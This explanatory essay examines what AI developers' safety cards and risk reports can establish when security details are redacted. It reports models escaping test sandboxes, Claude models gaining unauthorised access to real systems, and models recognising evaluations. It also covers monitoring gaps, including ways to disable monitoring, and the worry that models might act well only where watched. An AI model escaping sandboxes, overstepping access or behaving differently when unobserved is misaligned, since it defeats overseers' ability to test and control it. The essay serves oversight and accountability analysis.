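# What AI developers' safety cards can and cannot prove when security-sensitive details are withheld

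## What a safety card is and what assurance means

Several companies that build the largest AI models publish a safety document when they release a new model. The titles vary (model card, system card, risk report), so "safety card" here means any public safety summary that a developer writes about its own system. A typical card describes what the model can do, which dangerous uses the developer tested for, which safeguards it added to prevent or detect harm, and how much risk it thinks remains. Cards also leave out some details, because a full account of how a safeguard works and where it fails would help the people it is meant to stop.

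When a developer says that its safeguards work but withholds the details for security reasons, it is asking the public to take its word. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, made such a claim in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2. Fable runs behind classifiers, which are separate models that scan inputs or outputs and can block dangerous content. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with the previous version, and it says that the safeguards are as robust as before. Both statements can be true, because blocks would fall without any loss of protection if the new classifiers allowed harmless questions that the old ones stopped by mistake. But blocks would also fall if the new classifiers let more dangerous content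 through. To tell which happened, an outsider would want to know what the classifiers now allow, but an attacker could use the same information.

### From model cards to risk reports

The safety card began as the model card, a short structured document to accompany a machine-learning model, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists what a model card contains: basic information, intended uses and predictable unintended ones, performance measured across factors such as the affected group and the setting, a description of the training and evaluation data, and ethical caveats. None of these items deals directly with attackers.

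System cards widened the subject from the model to the whole system around it. Researchers at Meta argued in 2022 that a model rarely works alone, and that the same image classifier may behave differently in a tool that flags harmful content than in one that recommends posts. OpenAI told NTIA that a system's effects also depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. A document that covers the whole system has to cover these safeguards too, so its writers have to decide how much to reveal about them. The distinction between the names "model card" and "system card" has since mostly disappeared. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to itself in its second paragraph as a model card.

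Risk reports are the newest form. A developer issues them periodically to argue how much catastrophic risk its models pose, and they often cover several models and the company's internal use of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 relies on a February 2026 Risk Report and explains how the new model changes that report's analysis, so a reader needs both documents to follow the whole argument.

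The developer's own staff write all of these documents. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) examines 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies of their use. It distinguishes documentation from transparency, because a company may keep thorough internal records but publish little of them, and what it publishes may not reflect the most relevant details. The review also found that the people who produce documentation often lack the incentives and resources to do it well.

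Developers usually publish a card when they release the model, and may revise it later. Anthropic dated its Fable 5 card June 9, 2026 and revised it twice that month. In one revision, it changed the summary's description of alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions) from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. In the other, it rewrote several passages because it had changed how a safeguard behaved. Developers also publish cards for updates to existing models. OpenAI published one such card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7 as a web page and a PDF.

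There is less agreement about who the cards are for. In comments to NTIA, Hugging Face had a model's prospective user in mind, the Association for Computing Machinery referred to experts and trained members of the community, Mozilla saw a starting point for regulators' investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something the average person could understand. A few outsiders read the cards closely and publish what they find. The newsletter writer Zvi does this in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but acknowledges skipping parts of the 319-page card. Free Systems' *Model Cards* compares the cards of 28 models from nine developers and looks for gaps in their reporting.

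### How uneven the practice is

The Fable 5 card is 319 pages long, but its length is a poor guide to how much information it contains on any one question. Capability benchmarks take up more than fifty pages, while the section on attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards takes up about four. Those four pages cover testing by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), a bug bounty open to outsiders, internal attempts, and testing by other external testers. Overall, Anthropic concludes that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

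The Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, is only eight pages long including references, but it reports some unflattering results. When xAI gave the model explicitly malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud and harassment, the violation rate was 0.30. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, succeeded at a rate of 0.33. The card gives much less detail about outside testing. xAI writes that third-party evaluators tested an early version for misuse and deceptive behaviour, but it neither names them nor reports what they found.

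Many releases come with less than this. In October 2026 The Indian Express reported on a review by SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. For 31 of them (3.6%), the firm found a published safety result that a reader could match to the specific model, and for nine (1.1%) that result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

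SemiAnalysis counted only published results, so its figures leave out any tests that companies ran privately. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the firm's fairly demanding standard, under which a disclosure had to contain a measured result or a substantive finding, and a result for a main model did not carry over to its other sizes and versions. A developer that published a result for one model and released it in ten sizes would thus score one in ten. SemiAnalysis warned against using the shares to rank companies on safety, because companies name and divide their releases differently. It gave no comparable figures for US developers, so the count cannot show how far China and the US differ.

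However, the distinction SemiAnalysis draws between a company's stated policy and a model's results applies anywhere. DeepSeek, one of the nine, states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. SemiAnalysis did not count statements of this type, which describe the company's policy but not how a particular model performed.

Other reviewers have found gaps beyond China. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), using evidence collected up to November 2025, judged that companies outside the strongest performers remained "far behind on basic transparency". A company can also disclose less about a later model than an earlier one. NTIA noted that Meta listed the sources of its first LLaMA model's training data, with percentages, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. NTIA complained that readers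 of such documents struggle to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it.

### The four parts of assurance

Safety cards share some technical terms. Red-teaming means having people or automated tools attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A classifier screens what goes into or comes out of a model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, for example, an older and less capable model answers instead. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises stronger precautions. OpenAI's levels are called High and Critical, while Anthropic's CB-1 concerns known chemical or biological weapons and its CB-2 concerns novel ones. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

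Assurance is justified confidence in a claim. It requires a claim precise enough to be proven wrong, relevant evidence, an argument for why that evidence supports the claim, and a check by someone independent of whoever made the claim. The release of Mythos 5.2 shows how these requirements fit together. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but it has looser safeguards and is available only to a restricted set of users.

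Anthropic claimed that the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations is low. That claim is hard to disprove unless somebody has said what would count as more than low. Zvi raises this objection about a related judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the CB-2 threshold, but asks what kind of higher score would have crossed it.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The model could solve most of them only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

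The claim follows from that figure only if a model that rarely escapes in a test will also rarely escape in real use. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in one. Anthropic concedes that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The 3.1% may be accurate and still support the claim less well than the same figure would for a model that suspected nothing. The company says it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research into the model's internal workings, all of which could partly make up for this weakness.

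Three independent organisations tested the underlying model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and the firm Frontier Design. Their tests provide substantial evidence, but only for the claims they examined. The classifiers operate outside the underlying model, so testing the model alone cannot confirm that Fable's safeguards are as robust as before.

### Who does the checking

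Auditors commonly classify checks by how the checker is related to the organisation being checked. In first-party assurance, the developer examines its own system, as Anthropic did with its sandbox scenarios. This is often the best-informed check available because nobody else has the same access, but the developer also benefits from a good result.

Second-party assurance comes from someone with a direct interest in the system, usually a customer or business partner. For example, Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of the Firefox browser. Mozilla has good reason to get this right because its own product is at stake, but it had also worked closely with Anthropic all year. Its testimony is about how useful the model is for finding bugs, and provides little evidence of how well the safeguards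 hold.

Third-party assurance comes from a body that is independent of both the developer and its customers. AI testers are independent to varying degrees. They may depend on the developer for access, time, payment or permission to publish, and may receive a version that differs from the one on sale. xAI, for example, gave its outside evaluators an early snapshot but reported most of its own results on the final model. Anonymity weakens a check further. Anthropic cites an unnamed security firm for the finding that every other frontier model the firm tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Because the firm is unnamed, readers cannot ask it how many bugs it confirmed or which models it compared.

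A safety card that reports third-party work is still a first-party document, because the developer decides which outside findings to include and how to word them. The outside check is stronger evidence when the tester publishes its own account or signs a statement of what it examined and found.

### Three purposes of one document

Whether a card is good enough depends on what the reader wants from it, and a single card usually serves several purposes at once.

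One purpose of a safety card is to inform users. The Grok 4.20 card lists the languages the model supports and warns that xAI did not design the model for high-risk uses, such as autonomous decisions in medicine or law, without human oversight and expert validation. Someone choosing a writing assistant can use this information without knowing how any safeguard works.

A card can also record a commitment. When Anthropic writes that a model falls below CB-2, or that Fable 5 ships with a given set of classifiers, journalists, customers and regulators can later hold it to that dated statement. A change log helps by showing when the description changed. The record is still useful if the statement turns out to be wrong, and arguably more useful then.

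The most demanding purpose of a safety card is to support a decision to rely on the system. A hospital that connects a model to patient records, or a government that accepts a developer's word that its model will not help someone build a weapon, needs the claim to be true at the time of the decision, because a record that exposes the error a year later comes too late. They also need the claim to hold for the deployed configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, safeguards, tools and settings that people use. Winecoff and Bogen describe documentation as an input to other processes, such as third-party auditing, and that seems the right way to think of a card used for this purpose. The card can set out the claim and some of the evidence, but the independent check has to come from outside it. Security omissions matter most here, because the withheld details may be the ones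 the argument depends on.

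## What a developer's own account can establish

Withholding details limits what a safety card can prove, but other limits would remain even if the developer disclosed everything. If Anthropic had published every detail of the new classifiers on Fable 5.2, outsiders would still have had only Anthropic's account of how well they work. A developer can report only the tests it ran and the problems it found, and its results support some conclusions much better than others.

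### Five types of safety claim

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) sort safety claims into five types and list the materials an outsider would need to evaluate each. The four Oxford computer scientists want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to ask for these materials whenever a paper claims that an advanced model is safe enough. The table gives their examples. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, and uplift is the extra help a model gives someone trying to cause harm.

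| Type of claim | Example | Evidence it needs | What a card usually supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a benchmark | The prompts, the model version, the scoring rubric and the procedure for judging answers | A summary score, without the prompts or the raters' instructions |
| Alignment improvement | Training on human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model | The training set-up, the model that scored answers during training, the evaluation code and the base model | The percentage, and almost never the scoring model or the code |
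| Red-team summary | An external red team found no uplift towards weapons of mass destruction above the threshold | The test protocol, its scope, the threshold and the reason for it | A prose summary, and almost never the protocol or the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles behind the training, the rubric and the model itself | The refusal rate, without the jailbreaks or the rubric |
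| Risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A conclusion with a vague method, from internal testers only |

A refusal rate depends on how the developer judges the answers. If a model declines a request but gives half of the information anyway, its answer may count as a refusal under one rubric and a failure under another. Without the rubrics, a reader cannot tell whether one developer's 94% is better than another's 90%. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that differences in attack success rates often come from choices about measurement and have little to do with the quality of the attacks.

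The significance of an 80% reduction in toxic outputs depends on the starting rate. A drop from 10% toxic answers to 2% is an 80% reduction, and so is a drop from 1% to 0.2%, but the first model still produces ten times as many toxic answers. A red team that found no uplift above a threshold may have found no uplift at all, or a good deal of it just below the threshold. A 99% refusal rate applies only to the jailbreaks tested, which may all be similar.

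The risk summary is harder to check than the other four because no test measures "low risk" directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues call a claim descriptive if it only reports a result, such as a benchmark score, and normative if its author uses the result to argue that a model is ready for release, falls below a threshold or has adequate safeguards. They argue that the more consequential a claim is, the less of its evidence an outsider can reproduce. Ordinary image-recognition results come with code, a model and a fixed test set, while a model card's conclusion often comes without a traceable method.

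Publishing everything in the table would do much to settle the descriptive claims, since anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests. It would do less to settle the normative ones, because two competent readers could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the risk to critical infrastructure is low.

The last column of the table is partly a matter of judgement, because Vishwarupe and colleagues give no count of cards to support "almost never". They also mention an exception, an evaluation that Anthropic ran on a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents so that the results would be reproducible.

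### An error rate that users can act on

Even an incomplete card puts a dated claim on record, so readers can see when the developer has to correct it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update*, a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, the company added a changelog. In one entry, it clarified that red-teaming had covered only one key component of a monitoring system. This correction is material, meaning it could change a competent reader's conclusion.

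A card can also report results that make the developer look bad. OpenAI did so in November 2026 in the card for a new image classifier, which helps platforms find images of child sexual abuse. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but this method does not catch new ones. OpenAI's classifier, which the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children helped to develop, scores each image so that human reviewers can look at the most likely cases first. The company released it on November 16, initially to selected organisations, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

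Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in OpenAI's early evaluations, the classifier could cut the number of images for review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as the existing system. Its flags were about twice as likely to be correct. The second result follows from the first, because if 52% as many flags contain the same number of abusive images, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags as new abuse material in a separate test on images from services in actual use.

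The card also includes a much worse result. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. At these rates, it would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abusive images tagged as Black, and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 in the other groups. If the test images are representative of real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

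Rodriguez and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, nevertheless welcomed the card. They argue that a platform can use a known error rate to decide where to set its detection threshold and when to bring in human reviewers. A lower threshold catches more abuse but sends reviewers more harmless images. An earlier piece in Tech Policy Press also called for such cards, arguing that a team cannot build a sound safety net around a system without understanding its gaps.

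OpenAI took a risk by publishing the disparity. Rodriguez and colleagues write that other developers of such classifiers do not publish cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better or worse. A customer who compares products might therefore avoid the only one with a known weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to this kind of openness.

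The error rates are still first-party evidence. Outsiders cannot simply rerun the evaluation, because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries and OpenAI worked with them under restricted access. Customers' reviewers can count the false alarms among flagged images, but they don't see the abusive images the classifier missed unless they also review a sample of the unflagged ones. The 61.3% figure is about those missed images, so customers will find it harder to confirm than the 72% figure.

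### What 300 clean tests establish

A safety card may report that a safeguard passed every test. Suppose that a developer runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. If the safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would produce it only 5% of the time:

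(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If a developer runs 300 tests and sees no failures, it can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. This is called the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate, 300 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. But a 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar attempts.

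The figure of 10,000 failures is an upper bound. The true rate may be zero, and 300 clean tests cannot distinguish a perfect safeguard from one that fails once in 500 attempts. The bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. It may be fine for a filter against rude language, but it is a poor guarantee for a safeguard that one determined person might test thousands of times.

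The bound also depends on honest counting. One failure in 300 tests would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%. If a developer found that failure, fixed it and reported only a later clean run, readers would need to know about the first run to judge whether the fix was general or worked only for the case that had failed.

### When the bound lapses

The calculation is based on the assumption that the tests are a random sample of the attempts to get past the safeguard in use, and that the system tested is the same as the one in use. This assumption fails in three common situations.

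Attackers keep what works and may share it with others, so their attempts are not random. Once somebody finds a weakness, later attempts cluster around it, and the failure rate among them can be far above 1% even though the original tests were accurate. Tests that lack variety cause a similar problem. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single test than to 300 independent ones, so the true bound may be much weaker than one calculated for 300 independent tests.

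The tested system may also differ from the deployed one. In the cybersecurity evaluations that led to several incidents in 2026, Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers and monitoring that it normally adds at general release, although the models kept their safety training. These tests can show what the model itself might do, but not how often the public product would fail. It is more dangerous when a company tests a system with every safeguard in place but some people use it with fewer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's new controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

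Finally, the model may recognise the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concludes that models now distinguish evaluations from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Running more tests does not correct for this ability, called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 30,000 clean results are hardly better evidence than 300 of how it behaves in real use.

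An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and a harmless model always passes the test. If a dangerous model would pass only one time in 20, a pass reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.3%. But if a dangerous model recognises tests well enough to pass nine times in ten, the same published result reduces the chance only to about 4.5%.

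Anthropic argues in its August 2026 Risk Report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The example supports his second point, because the test has to reveal a dangerous model, and such a model may have the most reason to behave well in it. Zvi does see value in a trial period of internal use, provided that the company monitors it properly. The trial would put the model in situations closer to its real work.

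### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, that some of its safeguards had not been running where they should have been. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where people talk to its models and rate the answers.

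About 50,000 people had access to the models in this way and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic writes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people its biological safeguards are supposed to stop.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the classifiers passed nothing to reviewers. Staff could find out what had happened only from the raw transcripts.

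Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations covered topics with both harmless and harmful applications. Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

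This conclusion seems reasonable. The review covered every message, which is much better than a spot check, but its reliability depends on how rarely Sonnet 5 misses a harmful conversation. The sample of 30 is also small. By the same kind of calculation as for the 300 tests, finding nothing in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts would still be compatible with about 34 concerning ones among the 378. That matters because the label "red-teaming" does not rule out misuse. Anthropic admits that one of its vendors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions before April 2026, including as a red-teamer.

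Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. The report rated the relevant risk "very low", but the company now says the risk in February was "low". The blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and says it applies to known chemical and biological weapons.

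Anthropic also raised its current rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" to reflect greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it said that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The biological rating, by contrast, changed because the company had discovered a fact about the past.

There is no sign that Anthropic knew about the gap in February. Even an unredacted February report would have contained the same mistake, because a developer cannot report a gap it has not found. Anthropic writes that the discovery makes it more likely that there are other, similar problems it does not know about.

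A check against the company's own records might not have helped either. For the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review found the section largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and published them. A review like this can catch an author who describes the records too favourably, but in February the records contained no alerts from the feedback platforms because the logging was off.

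Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. The access had been open for several weeks before the tip. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and reports that nobody took the model itself or reached customer data.

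Zvi had been sceptical of periodic risk reports but wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. That is a good reason to trust the company's honesty, but its knowledge may still be incomplete.

### The transcripts that a first scan missed

Anthropic's first count of its cybersecurity incidents was too low. The company began reviewing its old tests on July 23, 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It disclosed them on July 30, after searching 141,006 test runs.

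In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which periods, models and types of evaluation these runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

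Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic identified that set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and then found the fourth incident in it. Anthropic had accurately reported in July that it had found three incidents, but a reader who concluded that only three had occurred would have been wrong.

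The same outside partner built the evaluations in which all four incidents happened. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, so the developer was mistaken about how its own test was set up. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude to varying degrees discounted or misread evidence that it was on the live internet, and was willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete its task. Evaluation awareness may make a model behave better than it otherwise would, but the model may also do real damage if it wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

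Anthropic argues in its August report that automated monitoring of its logs would reveal serious misbehaviour. Zvi replies that the company noticed the hacking incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He somewhat overstates his case when he writes that the models had open internet access in all 141,006 runs, since Anthropic says only that it believed Claude could have obtained access in those runs. But the incidents did go unnoticed at the time, and the first review also missed one of them.

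After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for closer review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The second search is much stronger evidence than the first because it was broader, and finding the known incidents again is a useful check on its accuracy. However, four cases are too few to show that it rarely misses incidents. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be better at finding similar incidents than different ones.

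## What developers withhold and their reasons

A developer that knows about a weakness has to decide how much to tell the public. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) omitted the gap on the feedback platforms because nobody had noticed it. But Anthropic also left out many things it knew about, and it usually marked those omissions.

### Redactions in the February report

Anthropic marks most of its redactions with a footnote that gives public safety or intellectual property as the reason. Many of the public-safety footnotes are in the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, including those beside the passages on how Anthropic vets customers who may use its models without classifiers, how its bug bounty works, and how far jailbreaks degrade a model's answers.

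Anthropic also removed an entire appendix and a section on its biological safeguards, along with their titles. The table of contents lists the appendix as redacted but omits the section, skipping from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9, so readers don't learn that the section exists until page 71.

Anthropic gives no reason for at least two redactions. One covers a recent change to the biological safeguards. The other covers the seventh of eight routes by which an attacker might get lasting help with a weapon. Anthropic explains why it considers the other seven routes rare or unlikely, but it withholds both this route and its argument about it. The overall rating of "very low but not negligible" therefore depends partly on a case that outsiders cannot examine. Readers can see that something was removed, but they cannot tell from a footnote about "some content" whether it was a clause or several pages.

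Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a companion document on Claude Opus 4.6, says the company removes text that it expects would directly increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Only the commercial test mentions public benefit. On a literal reading, Anthropic would withhold a detail that slightly increased the risk of misuse even if the public could learn a great deal from it. Technical employees and some outside reviewers can read the full text, and Anthropic asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. One reviewer, METR, discusses them in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026).

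In the November 2026 card for its child-safety image classifier, OpenAI published the classifier's miss rates but could not publish the test images. Anthropic gives less detail about jailbreaks. It writes that it has fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks testers found, and that the fixes took longer than it had hoped, but it does not say publicly how many there were or how long the fixes took. One reason for the difference may be that platforms need OpenAI's error rates to set up the classifier properly, while only Anthropic can repair its own classifiers.

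### Seven kinds of withheld detail

Sensitive details differ in how dangerous they are, who could misuse them and how long they stay dangerous. The table divides them into seven kinds. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Kind of detail | Who could misuse it | How long it stays sensitive | What a less specific version could tell the public |
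|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous test questions and answers | People trying to build a weapon | Indefinitely, because the science does not expire | The field tested, the scores, the comparison group and who did the grading |
| Test items that could leak into training data | Developers who want a flattering score, though leaks also happen by accident | Until the developer retires the test | The number of items, how experts wrote them and a few retired examples |
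| Safeguard design and thresholds | People trying to get past the safeguard | Until a redesign, or longer if the next version is similar | How often the safeguard misses harmful requests and blocks harmless ones |
| Monitoring coverage | Dishonest insiders, and AI agents that act against instructions | Until the developer closes the gap | The share of activity monitored and the share of alerts that a person reads |
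| Security controls | Thieves, including hostile states | Minutes for a password, years for the layout of a network | The types of control and the attackers they are not built to stop |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Anyone who can reach the system | Until the repair, or longer if related weaknesses remain | The number still open, their severity and their age |
| Commercial secrets | Competitors | Until competitors catch up | What a method achieved, without how it works |

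The February report's trial on acquiring biological weapons shows how much information a less specific version can include. Participants had two days to write a plan. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25% for the internet-only control group. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

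The public cannot see the plans or the grading rubric, but it can still find two weaknesses in this evidence, and knowing them would not help anyone build a weapon. First, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which is well within the stated margin, so the trial does not clearly show that the model was below the threshold. Second, Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the more capable model that the report is mainly about. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to both models anyway.

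Even harmless test items need protection, because a model that trains on them may do well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Anthropic reports that all the fixed public datasets in its alignment assessment contained canary strings, unique character sequences that let a developer find the files and exclude them from training. It also generates many of its test scenarios from scratch for each run. Anthropic has published Petri, a tool for automated alignment testing, but keeps a broader version internal, which it planned to share with an outside evaluator.

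Commercial secrets are the hardest kind to assess from outside because they are often central to a safety argument. In assessing whether Claude could sabotage a later model by corrupting its training data, Anthropic counts its review of that data as a moderate protection and says that automatic filters check much of the data but not all of it. Anthropic notes in a footnote there that it removed some content to protect intellectual property. The missing text may interest only competitors, or it may show how good the filters are. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a paper by the legal scholar Peter Swire that treats security and competitive motives separately, because the two kinds of secrecy are useful under different conditions. Labelling each redaction with its motive, as Anthropic mostly does, at least lets a reviewer ask whether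 the label is right.

### What Anthropic publishes about security and monitoring

The February report describes in some detail how Anthropic protects its model weights. It lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, approval by a second employee for access to the weights, and hardware keys for logging in. It omits the actual data limit and redacts part of the description of the second-employee approval. It also states that the controls are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or nation-states with the most advanced methods. A government worried about foreign spies would probably find that admission more useful than the list of controls.

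It gives even more detail on monitoring. For over 90% of employees, a Claude model reviews at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces for them. These reviews raise about 10,000 alerts a week. Another model discards common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

In pilot tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, and at least 98% in three smaller sets. Anthropic did not test the filter that discards false alarms, or the monitoring process from end to end. Because the filter can only remove alerts, the full process would catch at most 91% of similar attacks. Anthropic also concedes in the report that employees' checks of the agent's commands are weak even against simple deception, and that most users approve code changes automatically. It would probably have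 removed these passages if it had used redaction mainly to avoid embarrassment.

Anthropic made a similar choice in August about what to withhold. According to rud.is, its August report says that about half of the text its agents process passes through a monitor at some point, and that about 50 cases a week go to human reviewers. It also says that the monitoring does not cover all agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Only the unredacted version describes these weaknesses, because Anthropic wants to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The blog post describes the omission as reasonable but also as "a notable extra gap in transparency".

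### The case for withholding

A developer has to find every weakness in a safeguard because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a safeguard has 20 weaknesses and testing has an independent 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that none remains is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Even after thorough testing, a developer should expect some weaknesses to remain, and a detailed account of the tests would show attackers where the testers did not look.

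Some weaknesses remain unfixed long after the developer learns of them. Fixing a classifier involves a trade-off, because one that blocks more dangerous requests may also block more legitimate research. Anthropic says it runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers, which is sensible but takes time. If it published a weakness at the start of this process, attackers could use it until the fix was deployed. The harm from biological weapons could also be permanent, and Anthropic argues that robust defences against them are much harder to build than defences against cyberattacks.

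Publishing the details of safety tests and monitoring can also make both less reliable. Once test questions are online, a good score on them means less, and the developer has to write new questions whose results are hard to compare with earlier ones. Future models may also train on public descriptions of how their developer monitors them. A model that learned where monitoring is absent could behave well only where it is monitored.

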